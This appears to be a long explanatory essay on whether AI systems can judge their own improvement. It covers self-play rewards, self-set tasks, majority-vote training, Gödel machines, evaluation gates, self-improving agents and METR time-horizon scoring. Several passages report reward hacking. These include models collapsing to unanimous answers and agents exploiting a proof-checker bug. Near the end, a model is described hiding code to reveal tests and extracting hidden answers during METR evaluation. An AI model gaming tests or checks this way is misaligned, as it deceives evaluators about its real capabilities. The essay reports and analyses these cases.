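People have also narrowed the gap a little in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he said that beating a machine on even terms was currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

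None of this counts against the fixed measure, because the rules of Go determine an unbeatable way to play, whether or not anyone ever finds it. KataGo's reputation rests on a different measure, its average result against the opponents it usually meets. Researchers use the same kind of evidence for newer programs. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses people as the benchmark, and calls its agent superhuman because the agent led an online ranking of 14,616 players and beat its two highest-rated human opponents by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

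### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In Go, the program is rewarded for winning. For maths questions, developers commonly let a language model write out its own reasoning, then have a computer compare its final answer with a stored one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method raised one model's score on a maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method doesn't need human-written solutions, but people still supply the questions and answers.

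Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed those too. Their model sets its own coding tasks and then tries to solve them:

1. As the setter, the model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. As the solver, the model sees two of the three items (program, input and output) and has to supply the third. If the missing item is the program, the solver gets several examples of inputs and outputs, and a short description.
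4. The computer checks the answer by running the code. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen.

Training began with a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The setter's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. If the solver always or never succeeds, the setter earns 0, on the reasoning that the solver has nothing to learn from tasks that are trivial or impossible for it. Otherwise the setter earns 1 minus the success rate, so a task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the setter 0.75.

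The table compares the model with the best rival built from the same starting model, among those that Zhao and colleagues trained or tested. Each score is an average across code and maths tests, in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | Best with human-made tasks | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

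Zhao and colleagues emphasise the score of 50.4, the highest of any model they compared at that size. Their results show that a model can improve a good deal without human-made tasks, but not that self-set tasks are better in general, since two of the three starting models did better with human-made ones. The gain also grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

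All these models had already learned from human text and code. Running the code is an objective check, but Zhao and colleagues still had to decide that coding tasks were worth practising and that a good task is one the solver sometimes fails.

The setter can also earn a high reward for a problem that teaches the solver nothing useful. Suppose the setter writes a program that scrambles its input and prints a single digit, and the scrambling is too complicated for the solver to follow. The solver can only guess, and will be right about one time in ten. Over enough attempts, the setter earns a reward of about 0.9.

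*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses this difficulty in general. If the setter has enough freedom, it can get its best possible reward whatever the solver does. More training might then only bring the setter closer to useless tasks, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it brings a player closer to an unbeatable strategy. The paper therefore recommends stopping before the setter reaches its best strategy, while its tasks are still varied.

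Its own system works on whole software projects instead of short programs. One model plants bugs in existing code, specifies each bug with tests, and learns to fix it. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, more than the same model gained from human-written bug reports and tests. OpenAI's audits later found flaws in both benchmarks. The training needs no human-written tasks, but it still depends on human-written code.

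### Rewards from the model's own answers

Many questions have no program to check their answers. Some researchers instead have the model answer a question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the attempts that gave it. *TTRL* (2025), by Yuxin Zuo and colleagues, reports that this raised a small maths model's score on a competition from about 13% to 40% without using the correct answers.

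A model can learn from its own answers if training rewards the most common one. Suppose it answers a question ten times, giving the correct answer, 12, four times and six different wrong answers once each. Training rewards the four correct attempts, as it would with an answer key. This makes 12 more likely, so the model becomes reliable on a question it used to get right less than half the time. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes that mistake more likely instead.

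Votes become less reliable as questions get harder. In R-Zero, a system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), one copy of a model sets increasingly hard questions and another answers them by vote. The share of voted answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues, found that rewarding a model's majority answer at first worked about as well as rewarding the true one. With longer training, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. This earned it a perfect reward because its votes were unanimous, but it no longer solved the problems. One remedy they tried was to stop training when performance fell on a separate set of questions, which requires someone to know the answers to those questions.

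A related method rewards the model for confidence, measured by how strongly it favours particular next words. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that this worked nearly as well in maths as training on correct answers. But when confidence was measured with a fixed earlier copy of the model, the model learned to raise its score by adding a second problem, which it had already solved, to its answer.

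The reported gains may also exaggerate what these rewards teach. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, gave one Qwen maths model rewards at random. The model's score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when rewards were based on correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen model already had useful habits from its earlier training, and almost any reinforcement brought them out. If so, much of the improvement "without human labels" could come from the human text used in that earlier training.

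Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a closed system that receives nothing from outside, with an observer who judges whether its performance improves. The observer's judgement can't enter the system, so the system has to learn from a proxy. This makes it vulnerable to errors in the proxy, because training can only correct behaviour that scores badly on the proxy.

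In Schaul's example, an observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the system earns 1 point for each new proof of a statement from a given collection. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, which prevents the collapse seen with voting. The system could still spend years proving easy statements, increasing its score without getting closer to the proof she wants.

### Rewards from the world

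In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. When a human expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover a better plan that the expert would underrate. Silver and Sutton instead propose grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material.

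This removes the expert's advance judgement, but not necessarily people's reactions. If someone eats a cake and reports how it tastes, Silver and Sutton count that as grounded too, because the report is about a consequence of the recipe rather than a guess made from reading it.

The world contains an enormous number of measurable quantities, none of them labelled as the reward. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user choose. If a user asked for help with fitness, the reward would combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and a neural network would adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user was. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

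That makes the user the evaluator, and the result depends on how the signals are combined. Suppose a new routine adds 2,000 steps a day but reduces sleep by half an hour. If 1,000 steps are worth 1 point and an hour of sleep is worth 3, the routine gains 0.5 points. If an hour of sleep is worth 5, it loses 0.5. The step counter and the sleep monitor are equally accurate in both cases, but as with the engine's fuel and power, measuring both doesn't determine how much one is worth relative to the other.

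A grounded signal can also be a poor proxy. A fitness plan may raise someone's step count by having them pace around the kitchen late at night. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that the same creativity that finds moves without human precedent can also produce solutions that meet the stated terms of a reward but defeat its purpose. Users would quickly object to the pacing, but their feedback would be slower to reveal harm that takes years to appear.

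### Search without a fixed target

All these methods have a score to raise. Open-ended search aims to keep producing new things without a final target, as evolution and science seem to do. Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system produce a series of designs, theories or strategies and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error about item number *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The series is:

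- novel if, for any fixed *t*, there are always later items with a larger error;
- learnable if, for any fixed *T*, the error falls as *t* increases.

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. Imagine an engineer who watches a program design bridges and predicts the load each one will carry. After seeing ten designs, she might misjudge the eleventh by 2% and the thirtieth by 8%, so the designs are novel to her. If she would misjudge the thirtieth by only 2% after seeing the first 29, they are also learnable. Random digits are neither novel nor learnable, because later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones and seeing more of them doesn't help. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 isn't novel to anyone who has spotted the rule.

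Absolute Zero's reward for the setter is broadly similar, with the solver as the observer. It favours tasks that the solver can't yet do reliably but might learn. A human observer could find the same tasks repetitive.

This definition needs no human examples or human scores, but it is deliberately relative to an observer. If the bridges became too complicated for the engineer to learn from, the program would no longer be open-ended for her, though it might be for a colleague with a better memory. The definition also doesn't require the designs to be good. A program whose bridges collapsed in increasingly complicated ways could satisfy it, as long as somebody could learn the pattern.

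Hughes and colleagues deal with this partly through the choice of error measure, which reflects what the observer finds interesting. The engineer tries to predict the load a bridge will bear, while an architect might try to predict its outline. A series of bridges with the same strength but ever more surprising outlines would be open-ended for the architect but not for the engineer, who could soon predict the load for each new bridge.

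## Whether a machine can judge its own improvement

An open-ended system needs an observer, and so far people have either played that part or chosen the program that plays it. If they stopped, a program could go on rewriting its own code, but it is less obvious that any of the rewrites would count as improvements. The argument that none would is short:

1. A change is an improvement only by some evaluator's criterion.
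2. A program that works without people has no evaluator.
3. So its changes have no direction, and none of them makes it better or worse.

The first premise is the evaluator-relative view. The second doesn't follow from it, because it takes for granted that only humans can be evaluators.

Taken literally, that assumption is false. Birds preferred some nesting places to others long before there were people, and bacteria that swim towards sugar have a criterion that nobody chose. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why machines can't be evaluators when bacteria can.

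"Without people" is also ambiguous. Suppose engineers send a probe into deep space with a program that rewrites its own radio software and keeps whichever version sends more data per joule. After the engineers retire and everybody forgets the probe, nobody judges the rewrites, but some are still better than others by the engineers' criterion, and the probe can still measure the result. The argument could apply only to a program whose criterion doesn't come from people at all, and even then it needs the missing premise.

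### No view from outside

Benzon (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and the improved version then carries out the next improvement. Benzon doubts that an AI system could see its own code from outside, as a programmer does. His blog post is largely a conversation with the chatbot Claude, which generated most of the argument in reply to his questions.

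According to the argument, evolutionary search can improve a program, but people specify which variants count as fitter. A language model that examined its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, would find hundreds of billions of them with no readable meaning. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. On this argument, his theorem means that no system can fully analyse itself, so people will have to keep supplying the outside view.

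A program can improve its weights without reading them. AlphaGo Zero became much stronger at Go by playing games and adjusting to the results, though nobody could have explained what most of its weights did. Gödel's theorem is not much of an obstacle either. It implies that a system can't prove some facts about itself, but it can still prove many others. A program can also test a modified copy of itself from the outside, for example by timing it on a thousand sorting tasks.

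The post also correctly observes that people improved their own thinking by inventing writing, arithmetic and computers, without examining their neurons. This counts against the conclusion. If people could improve without seeing their brains from outside, then the lack of an outside view can't be what prevents a machine from improving itself.

### Whether new concepts need experience

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a better case for the missing premise in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that a physical process is not a computation until somebody assigns meanings to its states. The same sequence of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading over another.

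Whoever assigns the meanings must already have concepts, and Lerchner thinks these come from experience. People form the concept of red by seeing many red things and keeping what the experiences have in common. A clustering program can group red images, but he regards the result as a dense region in a space of numbers rather than a concept. He therefore puts consciousness before computation, because an experiencing agent, which he calls a mapmaker, has to exist before anything counts as a symbol.

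If he is right, a thermostat's setting means 20 degrees only to the people who read it that way. Similarly, "The program judged its new version to be better" would be a person's description of some voltages, and the program would have no judgement of its own.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, describe a possible limit on ability that rests on this argument, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from text full of human concepts, and they may only be able to recombine those concepts, not find new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only science from before Newton. They think this model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. A machine with this limit could compare versions of itself only by using concepts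 that people had already invented.

The weak part of the argument is the step from meaning to ability. Lerchner holds that meaning has no effect on what a machine does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol the voltage represents referred to nothing. But then a lack of meaning can't limit what the machine can do either. If the pre-Newtonian model failed to find relativity, the more likely reason is that it had no telescopes and couldn't do experiments. A single scholar in 1600 would have failed too. This fits Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that systems might form new concepts by learning from raw sensor data and testing their ideas against the physical world, though only as fast as experiments allow.

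*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple program that forms abstract concepts, which the paper defines by how the program operates, and uses them to apply old knowledge to new situations. Lerchner would presumably deny that these are concepts, because the program doesn't experience anything. Whether they count as concepts hardly matters for judging improvement. If a program discovered a hidden variable without being told about it, and predicted better as a result, it could use that variable to rank its later versions.

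Some philosophers reply to Lerchner that a device's physical organisation determines what it computes, so no mapmaker is necessary. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner by arguing that anyone who says different devices can carry out the same computation has already grouped them into a type, and that it takes a mapmaker to decide which devices belong to it. This is a reasonable point about the word "computation", but being an evaluator in the weak sense requires much less. A thermostat turns off the heating at its set temperature whether or not anybody reads the dial. It can also get the room's temperature wrong, for example if someone holds a lit match near it.

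Even if Lerchner is right about everything, his argument supports only the premise that evaluators must have experience, not that they must be human. A dog would qualify, and a machine might too, because Lerchner denies that his argument depends on biology and accepts that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. *Computation enables action*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that there is nothing magical about biological brains, but Lerchner can agree with that.

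### An observer outside a closed system

Schaul considers a closed system, which receives nothing from outside. He defines an improvement process as a pair made up of the system and an outside observer, by whose measure the agent inside keeps performing better. The observer may watch the agent at work or test a copy of it. Schaul does not specify what the observer has to be made of, so it need not be human, and the same system may be improving by one observer's measure but not by another's.

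Schaul counts the process only as self-modification if the agent has no internal feedback to use in place of the observer's judgement. With such feedback, the agent improves only if the feedback agrees well enough with the observer's measure and keeps agreeing as the agent changes. The agent must also keep trying a wide enough range of behaviour, because even perfect feedback can't help it learn a good move it never makes.

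He finds that none of the usual ways of training language models meets the first condition:

- Predicting the next word gives the model a firm standard, since the real text is there to compare with, but it is not closely enough related to what people want from the model.
- Human preferences agree with the observer by definition, but collecting them opens the system.
- A second model trained on stored preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

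Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow language games, each with a reliable score, while a critic decides only which games are worth playing. The critic can wait to see what the agent has learned from a game before deciding, which is much easier than judging every sentence, but the critic still has to share the observer's aims.

Schaul's example of an observer who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how easily the measure of improvement can shift. He describes the agent as improving itself while it proves more and more other statements. But the observer measures only whether the agent has proved the hypothesis, so by her measure it has not improved at all until it does.

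### A machine that has to prove its improvements

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that judges its own rewrites without an observer. It starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. It searches for a proof that a change to its own code would raise its expected utility, and makes the change only when it finds one.

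Gödel's theorem makes the machine overcautious, but it does not rule out this kind of self-inspection, contrary to the argument based on it. To prove that a new version beats the old one, the machine may have to prove that the old one would never have produced the right answer, however long it ran. No proof system can establish every truth of that kind. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any machine of this type therefore misses infinitely many real improvements. If its proof system is sound, however, every change it makes is a real improvement.

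No human has to approve the rewrites, but what counts as an improvement depends on the utility function, which the machine has from the start. Schmidhuber's design explains how a machine could judge the means to its goal, but takes the goal as given. Cox made a similar complaint about planning programs, which receive their goals without the reasons for them.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

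Most real systems can't prove that an update will help, so they rely on a gate, which is a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update. The gate might be a set of tests or another model acting as a reviewer. Moser and colleagues ask whether a gate could always decide correctly. It would have to be sound, meaning that it never accepts an update that isn't an improvement, and complete, meaning that it never rejects one that is. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate can be sound by rejecting every update or complete by accepting every update.

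They prove that no gate can have both, using a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0, and someone proposes to replace it with a program *q* that works like this:

1. *q* runs the gate on the proposal to install *q*.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0. It then scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
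3. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1. It then scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

The gate is wrong either way. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this manner.)

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If a randomised gate made the wrong decision at most a third of the time, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more common verdict, and that program would be a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. A program that only has to find one good update among many proposals, without judging them all, faces the same difficulty.

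As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can reliably answer any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible. Rejecting *q* loses nothing if somebody also proposes a program that simply outputs 1 and the gate accepts it. In practice, a system that proposes many updates may learn to predict the gate, and then produce updates designed to pass it rather than to raise the score.

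The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues don't treat a person as a program that always stops with an answer. They see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop, but it isn't evidence that people judge better. If a reviewer followed rules that a program could carry out, a version of *q* would defeat the reviewer too.

A machine can easily judge some improvements perfectly. If the criterion is shorter code, the gate can count the characters in both programs, and *q* can't change its own length in response to the verdict. The theorem applies only to criteria that depend on what a program computes, with no limit on its running time.

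### Passing more tests while getting worse

The contradiction disappears if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, runs each for at most a fixed number of steps, and picks the first that beats the current program within that limit. Its judgements of this bounded score are always correct. The earlier trick fails because the gate takes more steps to run than any candidate is allowed, so a candidate that runs the gate would exceed the limit and score 0.

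But the bounded score counts only right answers that arrive before the time limit, so it can rise while the true score, which counts all right answers, falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every update has this effect. The table shows their construction with six tasks.

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
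| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program fast at one more task and makes it give up on another. The gate detects only the first change, because a late answer and a wrong answer both score 0. This happens even though nobody has tried to trick the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would show that the original program could do all six tasks.

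Calling one of these scores "true" assumes that somebody can wait for the slow answers. A mathematician with a hard problem might be happy to wait, but an engineer whose program has to brake a car could not. For her, the bounded score is the true one, and all three updates are improvements. Moser and colleagues' impossibility proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. The proof assumes that there is a true score but doesn't specify whose it is, so it applies equally whether someone wants the output to be 0 or 1.

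### An agent that sets its own tests

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent can judge its own changes. The agent consisted of a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a harness (the code, prompts and tools that let the model act). In each of ten rounds, it had up to three hours to retrain the model, rewrite the harness or do both. Once a controlling program accepted a new version, that version carried out the next round.

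The controller checked only that the new version would load and run. Whether a change was worth making was up to the agent, which had to invent its own tests. In one run, the instructions were to choose a direction for improvement and to avoid losing existing abilities. In three others, they named a broad goal (reasoning, knowledge or the use of tools) but no benchmark. Qu and colleagues then measured the results on four benchmarks that the agent never saw:

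- GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions.
- AIME 2026 has 30 competition problems in mathematics.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical computing tasks.
- SimpleQA has short factual questions, of which they used 500.

The scores are percentages. Qu and colleagues do not report the simple average in the last column.

| Goal | GPQA | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
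| (before any changes) | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | 53.2 |
| Agent's own choice | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 | 52.3 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 53.3 |

Every run made progress on something without feedback from the benchmarks. In the knowledge run, the agent first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and used them to retrain the model, which raised the score to 88%. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, and the agent chose the steps itself.

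In the same run, scores fell by 12.2 points on GPQA and by more than half on Terminal-Bench, although the agent had instructions to preserve its other capabilities. Whether the final version is better overall depends on how much weight each test gets. If all four tests count equally, the average is almost unchanged from the start. The new version is a better choice than the old one for a reference assistant, but a worse choice for help with science questions.

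Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the figures describe single runs. The 3.3-point gain on AIME when the agent chose its own direction is just one more problem out of 30. The 6-point gain on SimpleQA is more convincing because it amounts to 30 more questions out of 500.

An outside judge did not always help. In a separate run, the agent was told to improve its SimpleQA score and could ask for that score, but it finished at 65.6%, well below where it started. The same arrangement worked better for Terminal-Bench, where the score reached 18.0%. Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the agent from outside, a position Benzon thinks a system can't take toward itself. When it worked on itself, the agent did better than both on SimpleQA in the knowledge run and on GPQA in the reasoning run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because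 the agent worked for about 25 to 29 hours in each run and the stronger models stopped after one to seven hours.

These results are good evidence that a machine can tell a better version of itself from a worse one. They are weaker evidence that it can have its own criterion for what counts as better, because people wrote the instructions and the model had learned what "reasoning" and "knowledge" mean from human text.

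In another case, agents applied a standard that differed from the official score. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and others in which agents tried to prove difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents reported the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The cheating agents were doing better by the checker's score, but those that objected were judging by something closer to the intended problem, like the engineers who found faults in SWE-bench Verified. The objecting agents presumably learned that standard from people, but nobody was applying it for them at the time.

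### Replacing the judge

If a fixed judge can be exploited, one response is to let the judge improve too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Its name comes partly from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the system keeps changes that do well in tests and requires no proofs.

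The system maintains a growing family of programs, some of which do a job, such as writing scientific papers, while others judge the results. It works in stages called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one judge stays fixed and grades all the work, so the scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the system produces rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. For papers, the anchor is a set of past decisions to accept or reject. For mathematical proofs, it is a set of human grades.
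3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current judge.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because grades from two judges don't mean the same thing.

The anchor prevents the judges from drifting. If the system measured each judge's accuracy on the anchor exactly, accuracy would rise with every replacement. If the measurements could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points, a replacement could lower accuracy by at most 4 points, because the new judge's score might be 2 points too high and the old one's 2 points too low.

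Iacob and colleagues tested the paper-writing programs by having four reviewing programs read the resulting papers. The table compares the best paper-writing program from their system with one from a similar search whose judge never changed.

| Reviewing program | Accepted from the fixed-judge writer | Accepted from the Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
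| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best Red Queen writer took about five times as much computation to find as the fixed-judge writer. Another Red Queen writer, found with nearly the same amount of computation as the fixed-judge writer, still averaged 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the best writer, but without that reviewer the best writer still leads by about 44% to 26%. All four reviewers prefer the best writer to the fixed-judge writer, but their agreement doesn't establish how good the papers are, since one reviewer accepts 86% of them and another accepts 5%. No human reviewer read any of the papers.

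The proof-writing results do depend on the measure. The best Red Queen program averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a program with a hand-designed method. But it earned full marks on only 48.3% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for the other program. It would therefore rank higher in a contest that adds up the marks, but lower for a mathematician who needs complete proofs. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

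Coding provides firmer evidence because the programs have to pass hidden tests. Adding a judge that improved over time raised the share of tasks passed from 75.0% to 82.1% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks.

The system's most interesting judge was selected using more than its anchor. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search had accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues regarded this as bias, so whenever a new judge took over, they collected the machine-written papers the old one had accepted and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. The search then found a judge that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, although it agreed with the human decisions less often than the lenient judge did.

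No human had decided whether those machine-written papers deserved rejection. Iacob and colleagues assumed they did, and treated similar acceptance rates as a sign of fairness. If the machine-written papers were worse on average than the human ones, the new judge is still too lenient towards them, and if they were better, it is too harsh. The anchor can't settle this because it contains no verdicts on the machine-written papers.

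The judge changes in this system, but the standard for choosing a judge always comes from people. Human verdicts are a convenient standard only while people can still tell good work from bad, which may not last as systems become more capable than the people who grade them.

### Changing the criterion itself

A system might also replace its anchor, but it is unclear what would make the new one better. Suppose a program that designs drone batteries to maximise minutes per gram could switch to maximising hours. The switch is a mistake if judged by minutes per gram, because it would lead to heavier batteries, but an improvement if judged by hours. A Gödel machine could rewrite its utility function, since that is part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility under the current function, so it would usually keep the function it had.

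A program with a further aim is better able to correct its own criterion. If the battery program also had the aim of keeping the drone in the air longer, it could find from test flights that minutes per gram is a poor guide to flight time and replace it with a better one. It would need neither a person's involvement nor a view of itself from outside.

This works only if there is a further aim to appeal to. If flight time were the program's ultimate aim, no test flight could show that it should have a different one. But people are in the same position. The lawyer who had wanted to become a partner could see her mistake because she cared more about her father's approval, and she might later question that too in light of something else she valued. If a machine can't be an evaluator because it can't justify its ultimate criterion, then people can't be evaluators either.

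## Measuring systems that have passed the human level

The drone's owner can compare her program's best battery with a human team's, but once the program always wins, she learns little more from the comparison. Measures of general ability have the same weakness, and the usual definitions of superintelligence also refer to people.

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. They acknowledge that the human level in these definitions changes over time. People with computers and good textbooks can do more than people without them, so the same machine could be superhuman in one decade and not in the next. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building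 one and asking it for the answer.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence using the technology of a fixed year, so that the standard doesn't change over time. A superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. Nobody can run this test, so someone has to estimate what the experts would have achieved. History is only a rough guide, because researchers in the 2010s kept getting better computers as they worked. The year is also a choice, and a system would probably qualify as superintelligent sooner if the year were 1950.

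Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition without a date, by which a system is superintelligent once it does as well alone as with help from a large group of people. This is a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people can use AI to improve their own contribution. They prefer the dated version, partly because the undated one is easy to misread. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

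### The Evaluation Problem

Developers who want to keep improving a system need frequent, numerical feedback on whether it is getting better in general. This feedback is hard to provide beyond the human level, a difficulty that Genewein and colleagues call the Evaluation Problem. Strong systems soon reach the maximum score on any fixed test. They may also find bugs in it, and an automated grader tends to miss behaviour that its designers didn't anticipate. People can't grade superhuman answers, or can't do it fast enough. Without good feedback, progress could stall or go in the wrong direction.

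Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to measure systems that have passed the human level. One is to automate the creation of tests, for example by having programs compete in zero-sum games, compress large amounts of data or set each other tasks. Judges that improve along with the system, like those of the Red Queen machine, would fit this approach. Automation can supply as many tests as anyone wants, but a practical evaluation can include only some of them, and nobody knows how to pick a set that measures general intelligence rather than separate skills.

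The other approach is to give systems an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, that they could keep advancing only if they were generally intelligent. No system would reach the top of that scale, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy. Somebody would also have to decide which discoveries count as progress.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and rank the kinds of feedback that systems learn from, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers first and a model's evaluation of its own work last. They observe that systems have improved themselves most where the feedback was most reliable. Their ranking helps developers choose how to check an answer, but they treat deciding what deserves evaluation as a separate, earlier question.

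### What counts as cheating

Evaluators' choices already have large effects on published figures. METR (2026), a nonprofit group that tests AI models, measures software ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model itself can run.

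In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
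|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting them as failures is METR's usual rule, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

The range is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves one of those five honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the three tasks it cheated on gives 50%, but from only two tasks.

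METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task within the "expected evaluation constraints". What counts as cheating therefore depends on what the task's writers intended, just as the status of an answer to an Erdős problem depends on what the person who posed it intended. A company that wants working software has good reason to count the exploits as failures, but a security team that wants to know what the model could do to a protected server might count them as successes.

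The time horizon uses people's time as a unit of measurement, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model has surpassed people. A horizon of 270 hours would mean that the model could do half the tasks that take a person nearly seven 40-hour weeks, but people can do those tasks too. The scale has no fixed top, but METR can extend it only with tasks for which it can time people or estimate how long they would need, which excludes any task that no person could ever do.

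### One model, two scores

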